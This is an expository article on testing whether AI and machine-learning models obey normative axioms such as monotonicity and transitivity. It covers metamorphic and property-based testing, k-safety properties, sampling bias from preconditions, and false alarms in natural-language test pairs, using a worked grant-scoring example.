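# Testing by sampling whether an AI model obeys a normative axiom

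## What it means for a generative model to obey a universal rule

A normative axiom is a rule about how choices, scores or beliefs ought to relate to one another in all cases, such as "more merit never lowers the score" or "if everyone prefers A to B, choose A". Economists and philosophers wrote most of these rules with human decision makers in mind. Researchers now check AI models against them too, partly because models rank, forecast and advise, and partly because a rule can be checked even when nobody knows the right answer to any single question. They usually test by sampling, which means asking the model a finite number of questions and looking for a set of answers that breaks the rule. How much such a test can establish depends on the logical form of the rule and on what kind of object the model is.

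### Prompts, tokens and random answers

A generative model M maps each prompt x to a probability distribution over answers, where M(y | x) is the probability that the model produces answer y. A prompt is all the text the model receives, including any standing instructions before the question. A language model builds its answer one token at a time, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities the model has computed, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer ends. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. Near zero, the most likely token is almost always drawn, and at higher values unlikely tokens appear more often.

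The map M is fixed, but any one answer is a random draw from it. Suppose a model marks essays from 1 to 6 and gives one essay a 4 with probability 0.7, a 5 with probability 0.25 and a 3 with probability 0.05. Someone who asks once will most likely see a 4 and learn little about the rest of the distribution.

### Four axioms

The classical axioms leave this randomness out. They presuppose one definite answer to each question.

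Take monotonicity: improving a good attribute never lowers the score, all else equal. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write the score as f(x, z), where z is the attribute of ethical interest, say years of experience, and x is everything else about the candidate. The axiom is then

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

The same x appears on both sides, which expresses the "all else equal" condition. A candidate with more experience but worse references may therefore score lower without any violation.

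Transitivity concerns choices between options. If A is preferable to B, and B to C, then A is preferable to C:

if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C, for all A, B and C.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) point out in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that preferences must be transitive to be represented by a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option always has the higher number. If a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no assignment of numbers can match its choices.

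For beliefs, the simplest axiom ties the probability of an event to the probability of its negation. The two must add up to one:

P(E) + P(not E) = 1, for every event E.

The Pareto principle comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In its weak form it covers only unanimity. If every member of a group prefers A to B, then whoever decides for the group ranks A above B:

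if A ≻ᵢ B for every person i, then A ≻ B.

A tester needs two scores to detect a breach of monotonicity, two probabilities for the negation rule, and three choices for transitivity. A single answer can reveal a breach of the Pareto principle if the prompt states what everyone prefers.

These formulas are normative because there are different kinds of arguments that one ought to conform to them. They do not describe how people or models in fact behave. The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. Imagine an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that will pay a penny for any swap it regards as an improvement. It starts with C, pays to get B, pays to get A, and pays to get C back. It is now three pence poorer with nothing to show for it, and the trader can begin again. The negation rule has a similar defence called the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however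 events turn out. An agent that puts 60% on rain and 60% on no rain should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. It spends £1.20 and exactly one ticket pays out, so it loses 20 pence whether or not it rains. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues which found that the incoherent probabilities and circular preferences of large language models can be exploited in these ways.

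A model that ranks applications for a committee doesn't trade with anyone, so the money pump is a weaker objection to circular rankings here than it first appears. The more direct practical problem is that whichever of the three options the committee picks, the model has ranked another above it.

The case for monotonicity rests on fairness. Wang and Gupta derive it from the social norm "do not penalize good attributes" and call it deontological, because it is a rule about how to treat each individual and not a target for average outcomes across groups. For example, people expect a babysitter's pay to rise with the hours worked, and the fine for illegal parking to rise with the time parked. The argument for the axiom depends on people agreeing that the attribute is good, and Wang and Gupta concede that people can object on ethical grounds to using grades and test scores to allocate places.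 The Pareto axiom requires less agreement, because when everyone prefers A to B, choosing B would not follow anyone's preference.

### Obedient, accurate and well-meaning are three different things

Wang and Gupta trained four models to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam from two inputs, undergraduate grade average and score on the law school admission test (LSAT). All four reached almost the same accuracy on unseen students, between 94.80% and 94.97%, but three of them broke monotonicity. The neural network rated a student with an LSAT score of 15 and a grade average of 2.7 above one with the same LSAT score and an average of 3.5. Although the training set held 19,064 students, some combinations of grade and test score were scarce, and the models may have fitted noise there. The fourth model, which Wang and Gupta constrained during training never to penalise a higher grade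 or test score, had slightly better test accuracy than the other three. The accuracy figures alone could not have shown which of the four models was monotonic.

A model can just as easily obey a rule without being accurate or useful. A model that gives every application a 4 never lowers a score when an application gains a merit. A forecaster that answers "50%" to every question satisfies the negation rule perfectly.

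If an axiom holds among the true answers, a model that violates it must be wrong somewhere, though a model that obeys it may also be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) bases its method on looking for such violations. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is 40%, we know before the tournament starts that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although we don't know which. This makes axioms attractive for testing models when the true answers are unavailable.

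The axioms place almost no restrictions on a model's aims. Andrews works with representation theorems, which show that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it, and that objective need not be a decent one. For example, a model that ranked applications strictly by how much they flattered the funder's director would be perfectly transitive. Andrews stresses that a fully coherent model may have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function, and cites a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger language models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes show unappealing goals.

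### One counterexample against any number of passes

All four axioms have the same logical form, which Fluri and colleagues write as P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) for all inputs. Whenever the inputs satisfy P, the outputs must satisfy Q. For monotonicity, P means "the second candidate is the first with one attribute improved" and Q means "the second score is at least as high". A counterexample is a set of inputs and outputs for which P is true and Q is false.

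A single counterexample refutes a universal claim. The two students with the same LSAT score show that the neural network is not monotonic, however many other pairs it puts in the right order. This holds only if the pair really satisfies the axiom's condition P. If the second candidate differs in some other way too, the pair is not a counterexample. Passing pairs cannot prove the claim, because even after 10,000 pairs in the right order, the next may fail. They can support a weaker conclusion, which is a limit on how often violations occur among cases like those tested.

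The best-known formulation comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." He based his argument on a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore only do what Dijkstra called "testing by sampling", and in his lecture *On the reliability of programs* he warned that this will miss whole classes of critical cases.

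Dijkstra insisted that a machine be correct in all cases, even though it will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which fraction. The same holds for a model that scores people. Its users will submit few of the possible applications, but each applicant is entitled to have the rule followed.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* finds an exception to the remark in Dijkstra's own text: a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by running it on all of them. This works when the inputs are few and the function is deterministic. Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and to reason from its internal structure. Wang and Gupta's constrained model does this on a small scale, since its construction guarantees monotonicity, which then needs no testing. But that guarantee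 relies on a separate numerical input for each attribute, so that the model can be built never to slope downward along it. A language model that reads free text has no separate input for merit, so it can't be constrained in the same way.

### Scoring grant applications

Grant review is a realistic example. In September 2026 it emerged that CRANE, a research network funded by the national funding body UK Research and Innovation, had used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE promised to repeat the review after a backlash. Funders disagree about the practice. Sandström and Thelwall's *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal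 Quality?* (2026) describes how La Caixa uses language models to pick out weak proposals but rejects one early only if two human experts agree. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids its reviewers to obtain any assessment of a proposal's merit from an AI system.

It is hard to measure how accurately a model scores grant applications. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, ran six models on 2,267 British applications and stressed that no gold standard exists for the right score. Their best model's rankings correlated at 0.19 on average with those of individual reviewers, but the reviewers correlated with one another at only 0.24. Testing whether a model obeys an axiom avoids this problem because it requires no correct score for any application.

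So let an application be a list F of facts, each a plain sentence: "The team has completed a pilot study with 40 participants", "The budget includes a data manager". The model reads the list and returns a score S(F) from 1 to 6. A merit m is a fact that counts in favour of the application and leaves everything else about it unchanged. The axiom is that adding a merit must not lower the score:

S(F ∪ {m}) ≥ S(F), for every list F and every merit m not already in it.

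If an application scores 4 without the pilot study and 3 with it, the scores break the rule, whatever the application deserved. Equal scores are acceptable, so a model can also comply by failing to detect the pilot study's merit. This is plausible because Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, damaged six real proposals in 42 ways, for example by removing key staff or inflating the budget, and found that the models' reviews detected the damage only 21.2% of the time.

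Three difficulties stand between this axiom and a test of it.

A generative model's answers can vary from run to run. When Thorne and colleagues had a model score the same proposals repeatedly in a single pass, the intra-class correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between proposals, was 0.14. Most of the rest was noise between runs. A score that drops from 4 to 3 after a merit is added might therefore have dropped without the addition. Thelwall and colleagues dealt with the noise by averaging up to ten scores per proposal, but that average is still random. The axiom as written compares two fixed numbers, so anyone applying it to a model whose scores vary has to decide which numbers to compare.

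The input space is vast. Suppose there are only 30 possible facts, all of them merits, each with one fixed wording and always in the same order. There are then 30 × 2²⁹, or about 16 billion, comparisons between a list and the same list with one more merit. At one comparison per second, testing them all would take more than 500 years, and real applications are not limited to 30 fixed sentences.

Violations may also be rare. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, on 400,000 positions and their mirror images. Mirroring swaps White and Black, which should leave the evaluation unchanged. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the two evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in about one position in 10,000. A test of only a thousand positions would most likely have found no failure of that size.

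## Turning an axiom into an executable test

A test of a model consists of some inputs, one or more calls to the model, and an oracle, which decides whether the outputs pass. The oracle for a program that adds numbers can be a table of sums, but nobody has a table of the scores that grant applications deserve to use for testing a model that scores them.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

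Liu, Kuo and colleagues, in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, define the oracle problem as having no oracle, or having one that takes too many resources to use. Grant scoring is a case of the first kind if the disagreement among reviewers means that there is no right score, and of the second if a large enough panel could determine the right score. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains that language models make the problem worse because their outputs are open-ended and vary between runs, several answers may be acceptable, and small changes of context can alter them. Companies also usually have no labelled examples for testing, because they now use ready-trained models instead of labelling a large set of examples to train their own.

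Metamorphic testing checks a program by comparing its outputs with one another, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They objected that testers studied failed tests and ignored passed ones, although a passed test is a good starting point for making another. In one of their examples, a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network reports that the distance from c to a is 34, by way of d and b. On a large network, nobody can easily check that 34 is the minimum. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from a to c must also be 34, and the distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. Checking these distances exposes a bug in the line of code that updates distances, even though the tester never learns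 the true distance.

A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Terragni writes it as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, meaning that if the inputs satisfy the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation Rₒ. The tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input so that Rᵢ holds, runs the program on both and checks Rₒ. The tester writes the relation once and can then use it as the oracle for millions of generated cases. It is only a partial oracle, because a program that returned zero for every distance would satisfy both relations above.

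Normative axioms already have this form, since each requires inputs satisfying P to have outputs satisfying Q. The tester still needs a way to produce inputs that satisfy P. For monotonicity, the tester can take any application and add a merit. Transitivity is harder because its condition concerns the model's own answers. The tester can't choose A, B and C in advance so that the model prefers A to B and B to C, and must first ask those two questions to see whether it does. Chen and colleagues allowed for this from the start by deriving the follow-up test from both the source input and its output. In another of their examples, a faulty search program correctly finds the number 25 in sixth place in a sorted list of seven. They then search for the numbers on either side, 18 and 40, and the program finds neither.

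### How many runs a violation takes

A counterexample to monotonicity consists of two runs, neither of which breaks the rule alone. Computer scientists call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) credits Clarkson and Schneider with coining the term in 2008. A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation shows up in some set of at most k runs and cannot be undone by adding more runs. For example, "Scores lie between 1 and 6" is a 1-safety property.

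*Cartesian Hoare Logic for Verifying k-Safety Properties* (Sousa and Dillig, 2016) treats monotonicity as a 2-safety property, meaning that two runs are enough to show a violation. Transitivity takes three runs, and associativity, the rule that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), takes four. By the same count, the negation rule for probabilities is a 2-safety property, and the Pareto principle is a 1-safety property if the prompt states everyone's preferences.

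A transitivity test only needs to check sets of three options, as long as the model has to pick a winner in every pair, because any longer preference cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle of three, and if C beats A, then A, B and C do. Repeating this comparison reduces any longer cycle to three options.

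Such errors are easy to make in ordinary software too. Sousa and Dillig take a real example from a programmers' forum, a method for ranking poker hands that compares a full house with three of a kind incorrectly. As a result, its rankings are not transitive, and programs that rely on it can crash or lose hands from a collection.

A larger k also requires more calls to the model. Testing a 3-safety property 5,000 times takes 15,000 calls. The number of possible tests also grows with k, since 100 applications form 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples. A tester can make fewer calls by asking about each pair once and reusing those 4,950 answers to check all the triples, provided the model would give the same answer each time.

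Some requirements, such as that a model's average score over all runs be at least 3.5, are not k-safety properties for any k. Later runs could always raise the average, no matter how low the scores have been so far.

### Weak, strong and group monotonicity

Before coding a monotonicity test, one has to decide what may differ between the two inputs besides the feature being tested. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, distinguish several versions of the axiom, using bank loans as their example. The model's inputs are an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, number of children and length of current contract, and its output is no loan or a low, medium or high one. Among the five customers in the training data, a longer contract always goes with an equal or larger loan.

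Sharma and Wehrheim show a decision tree that a learning algorithm could produce from these five customers, and it classifies all five correctly. For contracts shorter than 10, customers with an income below 30 get no loan and the rest get a high one. For contracts of 10 or more, customers with an income below 50 get a medium loan and the rest get a high one.

A model is *weakly monotone* in a feature if raising that feature, with every other feature unchanged, never lowers the prediction. Most writers use "monotonicity" in this sense. The tree is not weakly monotone in contract length, even though its training data are monotone and it fits them perfectly. A childless applicant with an income of 30 gets a high loan with a contract of 9 but a medium loan with a contract of 10.

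*Strong monotonicity* drops the "all else equal" condition. If one applicant's value is at least as high as another's, the first must get at least as good a prediction, however their other features differ. The tree is weakly monotone in income but not strongly, because an applicant with an income of 30 and a contract of 9 gets a high loan, while one with an income of 40 and a contract of 11 gets only a medium one. Strong monotonicity also requires two applicants with the same income to get the same loan, because each has an income at least as high as the other's. A model that is strongly monotone in income can therefore use only income.

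*Group monotonicity* covers several features. In its weak form, no feature in the group falls and the others stay fixed, while the strong form lets the others change freely. A model that is weakly monotone in each of income and contract length is also weakly monotone in both together, since one can raise the income first and then the contract length. But a tester who changes both at once can still miss a violation. If the income rises from 30 to 50 while the contract rises from 9 to 10, the tree grants a high loan both times, because the extra income masks the effect of the longer contract.

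The grant-scoring axiom is weak monotonicity for a single feature, so the test adds one merit and repeats every other fact word for word. Strong monotonicity would require every application with a pilot study to score at least as high as every application without one, which no funder would want.

### A specification in NOMOS

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces NOMOS, a language for writing such rules. In one example, a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset on people with criminal records, predicts who will offend again. The rule that more felonies must not lower the predicted risk takes 13 lines to specify.

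Line 1 declares an input, x1, one person from the data. Line 2 reads that person's first feature, the number of felonies, into v1. Line 3 adds a random whole number from 1 to 10 to v1 and stores the sum as v2. Line 4 copies the person as x2, with v2 felonies and everything else unchanged, so this tests weak monotonicity. Line 5, the precondition `requires v2 <= 20`, keeps the invented person within sensible limits.

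Lines 6 and 7 declare two outputs, d1 and d2. Lines 8 to 11 are ordinary Python code that calls the model once on x1 and once on x2. Line 12 is a comment explaining that 0 means low risk, 1 medium and 2 high. Line 13 is the postcondition, `ensures d1 <= d2`.

A compiler turns these lines into a test harness, a program that loops until it has completed a set number of tests. In each round the harness draws a person at random, makes the altered copy and checks the precondition. If the copy has more than 20 felonies, the harness draws again and doesn't count the attempt. Otherwise it calls the model twice, checks the postcondition and stores any pair that breaks it. Violations that come from the same random choices count as one bug.

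In 2022, Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for models trained on six datasets. They ran 5,000 tests per property, repeated everything with ten random seeds and averaged the results. At least one model violated 24 of the 30 properties.

| Dataset and task | Model | Properties violated | Unique bugs | Bugs per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, risk of reoffending | Neural network | 7 of 12 | 960.0 | 16.0 |
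| COMPAS | Decision tree | 6 of 12 | 294.8 | 4.9 |
| GermanCredit, lending decisions | Neural network | 6 of 10 | 295.2 | 5.9 |
| GermanCredit | Decision tree | 6 of 10 | 286.9 | 5.7 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Neural network | 1 of 1 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| SpeechCommand, spoken commands | Neural network | 1 of 1 | 14.2 | 2.8 |
| HotelReview, tone of hotel reviews | Neural network | 4 of 4 | 3,288.0 | 164.4 |
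| LunarLander, landing a spacecraft | Trained policy | 2 of 2 | 3,459.0 | 345.9 |

These were small models, and the counts are not evidence about current ones. For the COMPAS network alone, the average number of bugs per property ranged from 0.5 to 619.7. An average of 0.5 over ten runs means five bugs in all, so at least half of the runs found none in 5,000 tests. Someone who had done only one of those runs would have missed that the model violates the property.

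The tests found no violations of six properties. For four of them, Christakis and colleagues noticed that the feature being tested almost never affected the prediction. The instalment rate, for example, had almost no effect on the credit models' predictions, so changing it could hardly move them in the wrong direction.

Some of these rules still need correct answers. The MNIST rule requires a model that reads a blurred digit correctly to also read the sharp original correctly, so checking it takes the true label. LunarLander involves chance, so one crash proves little. The specification therefore has the policy play ten games from the original starting position and ten from an easier one, and requires at least as many successful landings from the easier start. Because it compares twenty games, it is a 20-safety property. Each easier game uses the same random seed as its harder counterpart,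 so that luck cannot make the easier game the harder one. Matching the seeds works only where the tester controls the source of the randomness.

Making twenty calls per test takes time, and it also costs money if a company charges for each call. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) presents LaZ, an extension of NOMOS that skips calls that can no longer change a test's result. Before each call, LaZ computes the range of values that the outputs could still take. Suppose that after 15 of the 20 LunarLander games the policy has won six from the harder start and two from the easier one, with three games left from the easier start. It can win at most five from the easier start, which is fewer than six, so the test has already failed and LaZ skips the remaining five games. LaZ also tries different orders of the calls on a tenth of the tests and keeps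 the fastest. On 32 specifications it found the same number of bugs as NOMOS. It was faster on 31 of them, by up to 60%, and the median gain over all 32 was 33%.

The same reasoning lets a test of these axioms skip some calls. If an application without the merit scores 1, the lowest possible score, adding the merit cannot lower the score, so the second call is unnecessary. For transitivity, the third question is needed only if the first two answers form a chain. If the model picks A over B and also C over B, no answer about A and C can complete a cycle.

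### Property-based testing step by step

NOMOS usually draws its source inputs from an existing dataset. If there is none, a program has to generate them, as is usual in property-based testing. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool of the same name for the programming language Haskell, and its procedure can be applied to models almost unchanged.

The tester first writes the law as a function that returns true or false. In one of Claessen and Hughes's examples, the law is that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed. The function for this law is one line of code and takes the two lists as arguments.

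QuickCheck then needs a generator, a procedure that draws random test inputs. It has built-in generators for common types such as whole numbers and lists, and the tester writes any others. QuickCheck starts with small cases and gradually allows larger ones. By default it stops after 100 passed tests. Claessen and Hughes call this number rather arbitrary, and the user can change it.

Many laws hold only under a condition. For example, inserting a number into a list in the proper place gives a sorted list only if the list was already sorted. QuickCheck discards any case that doesn't meet the condition and draws another. To avoid searching forever, it stops after 1,000 candidates by default and reports how many valid tests it ran. The user has to decide whether that number is enough.

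If a case fails, QuickCheck prints it. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately misstated the reversal law by leaving the two reversed lists in their original order, the first test failed on the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Joining these lists and reversing the result gives [1, −2, 2], but under the false law it would be [2, 1, −2].

Counterexamples from random generators are often much larger than this and hard to read, so later tools shrink them. A shrinking tool tries simpler variants of the failing case, keeps any variant that still fails, and repeats this until none of the variants it tries fails. The original QuickCheck did not shrink counterexamples, but Claessen and Hughes mention that a user, Andy Gill, extended it with a method that lists smaller values similar to the failing one. Shrinking became part of the tool with version 2, and *ANNOUNCE* (Bringert, 2006) lists it first among the highlights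 of that version's development release.

Shrinking can make a test case invalid. If the law applies only to sorted lists, a shrunken list may no longer be sorted, and its failure is then not evidence against the law. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) describes how Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for property-based testing, avoids this. Hypothesis records the generator's random choices as a string of zeros and ones, shortens or simplifies the string, and runs the generator again on the result. In the paper's example, a program crashes on lopsided trees, and Hypothesis reduces the string behind the failing tree from 25 digits to 7. Every shrunken case comes from the generator, so if the generator makes only valid cases, the shrunken ones are valid too.

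Suppose a grant application contains 15 facts and its score drops when the pilot study is added. Shrinking would remove facts one by one and might leave only two. The tester could then see which fact interacts badly with the pilot study. The method assumes that a failing case will fail again on the next run, which is doubtful for a model whose answers vary.

### How preconditions skew the sample

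Discarding invalid cases changes the mixture of cases that remain. Claessen and Hughes found this when they tested the law about inserting into a sorted list. QuickCheck reported 100 passed tests, but 43% of them were insertions into an empty list. In another run, 49% of the lists were empty, 32% had one element, and only 19% had two or more. This happens because the precondition requires a sorted list. Every list with no element or one is sorted, but only about half of random two-element lists are, and five different numbers in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of being sorted. QuickCheck therefore discards most of the longer lists, where a faulty insertion would show.

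Claessen and Hughes found a worse case of this problem when they tested a program for unification, which looks for a way to fill in the variables of two expressions so that they become identical. This is trivial if one of the expressions is just a variable. The program passed every test, but they then discovered that over 95% of the valid cases were of this trivial kind, and wrote of a "false sense of security".

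Their remedy is a generator that builds valid cases directly. For the insertion law, they generate sorted lists and discard nothing. For unification, they make two copies of a random expression and replace different parts of each with variables, which usually gives a pair that can be unified. The share of trivial cases fell to 20–25%. Users can also set minimum shares for particular kinds of case. According to its changelog (QuickCheck, 2026), the tool first failed tests for missing these minimums in 2015 and added a statistically sound check for shortfalls in 2018.

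Grant applications have the same problem. Suppose the pool has 20 topics with two incompatible sentences each, such as "The budget includes a data manager" and "The budget does not include a data manager". The tester draws sentences at random and discards any application that contradicts itself. This leaves 97% of the applications with 2 sentences, 22% of those with 10, and 1.3% of those with 15. The test would run mostly on applications much shorter than the ones funders receive.

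Choosing at random for each topic between the first sentence, the second and neither avoids contradictions. But it skews the lengths, because nearly all applications then have between 9 and 18 sentences, and only about one in 6,000 has five or fewer. It is better to draw the length first and then the topics.

The choice of test cases affects how many violations a test finds. Sharma and Wehrheim trained 90 models and looked for violations of weak group monotonicity, with a limit of about 1,000 test cases per model for each method. Hypothesis found violations in 42 models. Adaptive random testing, which picks each new pair to lie far from the earlier ones, found them in 58, and a directed search found them in 68.

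### The grant-scoring test

The test of the grant-scoring axiom fits in a few lines of pseudocode. Each of the 20 topics has one sentence describing a merit and one describing its opposite.

```
repeat 100 times:
    t = a random topic
    m = the merit sentence of t
    n = a random whole number from 1 to 19
    F = one random sentence from each of n topics other than t

    before = score(F)                  # first run
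    after  = score(F with m added)     # second run

    if after < before:                 # postcondition broken
        report shrink(F, m), before, after
    record n and t                     # to inspect the sample later
```

The function `score` puts the sentences into a fixed prompt, sends it to the model and reads a number from 1 to 6 from the answer. The tester also needs a rule for answers without such a number, because silently counting them as passes would make the model look better than it is. The function `shrink` removes sentences from F as long as adding m still lowers the score.

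The program picks the merit m first and then draws the other facts, F, from the remaining topics, so m never repeats or contradicts a fact in F and no draws need to be discarded. If the program drew F first and discarded the clashes, long applications would again be underrepresented, because one with 18 facts would be kept only 2 times in 20.

Human judgement of quality enters at a single point, the choice of which sentences are merits.

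The line that compares `after` with `before` treats each score as a fixed number. The model from the previous section gives an essay a 4 with probability 0.7, a 5 with probability 0.25 and a 3 with probability 0.05. Suppose it scores a grant application with the same probabilities, and adding a merit does not change them. The second score will still be lower than the first in about 22% of pairs, and the program will report each of these as a violation.

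## Test pairs in natural language and false alarms

Even without random variation in a model's answers, a test can report a violation where there is none, because the two texts in a pair may differ in more ways than the tester intended.

### Raising a column and adding a sentence

The NOMOS test of the COMPAS models compared two rows of numbers that differed only in the felony count. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an even simpler example, the rule that x² = (−x)². A program can negate x and compare the two squares without error, so if the test fails, either the squaring function or the rule is wrong.

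Text has no columns as a table does, so to change one fact the tester has to change words, and it is hard to tell what else that alters. The simplest relation for text requires a paraphrase to get the same answer as the original. Cho and colleagues note that "highest" can replace "tallest" in "What's the tallest building?" without changing the right answer. But if "superb" replaces "great" in a film review, a model that rates sentiment may have good reason to raise its score. In another of their cases, a program that inserts spelling mistakes changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?"

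The grant-scoring test avoids paraphrase because it only adds a sentence. However, the added sentence can lead a reader to draw new conclusions from the original ones.

### "All else equal" as a premise

Researchers who run survey experiments have the same problem with human readers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, discuss a study that described a country developing nuclear weapons and asked people whether they would support attacking it. Some people read that the country was "a democracy", others that it was not. The label also affected where people thought the country was, so a difference in their answers might not reflect their views on democracy. Drawing that conclusion requires what Dafoe and colleagues call *information equivalence*, which means that both versions leave the reader with the same beliefs about all the background facts.

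For grant applications, let B(F) be what a reader of the list F believes about matters other than the merit m. The premise is then

B(F ∪ {m}) = B(F).

A lower score for the longer list breaks the axiom only if this premise holds and m really is a merit in that application.

Dafoe and colleagues expect the premise to fail often. If readers have realistic beliefs and update them by the laws of probability, new information about one attribute will change their beliefs about every attribute correlated with it in the real world. Language models show a similar effect. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) describes an experiment in which models played consumers deciding whether to buy 40 products at various prices. Changing the price in the prompt also changed factors that the prompt had left unspecified, and the resulting demand curves were implausible compared with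 those from a sample of real people.

Adding the merit used so far, "The team has completed a pilot study with 40 participants", to an application that reports no pilot results can reasonably lower its score. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain that weak praise can lower a reader's opinion because the reader notices that stronger evidence is missing and infers that it doesn't exist. Suppose half of all pilot studies succeed, and applicants report 90% of successes but only 10% of failures. Of 100 teams with a completed pilot, 50 will not report the result, and 45 of those had a failure. A reader who learns of the pilot and sees no result should therefore put the chance that it failed at 90%. If the score falls for this reason, the pair is not a counterexample, because the premise does not hold.

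The same merit, a completed pilot, counts in favour of most applications, but not clearly of one that includes the sentence "The budget sets aside £60,000 for a pilot study". With the merit added, the applicants are asking for money to do what they have already done, and a reviewer may well mark them down for it. The reader can see this conflict without guessing at anything unstated.

The generator in the previous section can produce both pairs, because it rules out contradictions but not awkward combinations. With 20 topics of two sentences each, someone looking for awkward combinations would have to check each of the 20 merits against 38 other sentences, or 760 combinations. They would still miss problems that arise only from three sentences together.

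The tester should decide which combinations to exclude before running the test. A tester who looks for an implied fact only after the model fails will nearly always find one, so almost no result would count against the model.

Stating the result can repair the first pair: "The team has completed a pilot study with 40 participants, which met all its targets." Dafoe and colleagues tried this kind of repair on people and found that specifying a detail balanced beliefs about that detail and others closely tied to it, but not about the rest. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Scenarios in which chance had decided the attribute tended to balance all background beliefs. A grant application could say that the university assigned its data managers by lottery, so that having one is not evidence of how well run the team is, but few real applications contain such a sentence.

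Dafoe and colleagues also recommend placebo tests, which check for an effect that ought to be zero. A tester could ask the model how well funded the host university is, once with the pilot study in the list and once without. Different answers would show that the model infers something the sentence doesn't state, but not whether the inference is reasonable. An unreasonable inference would be a fault in the model rather than in the pair.

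### How many reported failures are real

Cho and colleagues measured how often tests on text raise false alarms. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for natural language, and collected 191 relations covering 24 tasks. They implemented 36 of these and ran them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which were current in 2023 and 2024. The models had to answer questions about a passage, decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate the sentiment of a text, and name the relation between two people or things. The team sampled 1,000 texts for each task and ran 561,267 tests in total.

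Ordinary code made the simple changes, such as adding typos. Hermes 2 made the harder ones, such as paraphrases, although it was also one of the models under test. For free-text answers, a small language model rated how similar two answers were, and the program counted them as equivalent if the rating was above 0.8.

On average, the models failed 18% of the tests. GPT-4 failed 14%, Llama 3 18% and Hermes 2 21%. Failure rates varied more by task, from 12% for answering questions to 32% for naming relations, and most by the relation tested, from 0% to 80%. The 80% rate was for a relation that swaps two entities in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, and requires the opposite answer.

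Cho and colleagues then drew three failures at random from each combination of model, task and relation. The three authors divided these among themselves, compared the inputs and outputs, and gave each failure one of seven labels. The paper gives the sample size as 967 in most places and 937 in one. The authors judged 62% of the failures to be genuine faults, so about 38% were false alarms.

The most common cause of false alarms was a bad transformation, which changed the text too much for the answer to stay the same or too little for it to change. Most of the others came from errors in comparing outputs. For example, when a passage did not contain the answer, the program often relied on a similarity score that treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different. Asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model could correctly answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and the program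 counted this as a failure. Comparison errors did not occur in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the model picks one of three labels and the program only checks whether two labels match.

If 62% of all the failures were genuine, the models would really have failed about 11% of the tests, not 18%. This estimate is rough because Cho and colleagues sampled equally from every combination to keep the relations with the most failures from dominating. The share of false alarms among all the failures may therefore be higher or lower than 38%. Terragni considers 38% comparable to the false-alarm rates in earlier metamorphic testing of language software, where published rates range from 0% to 57%.

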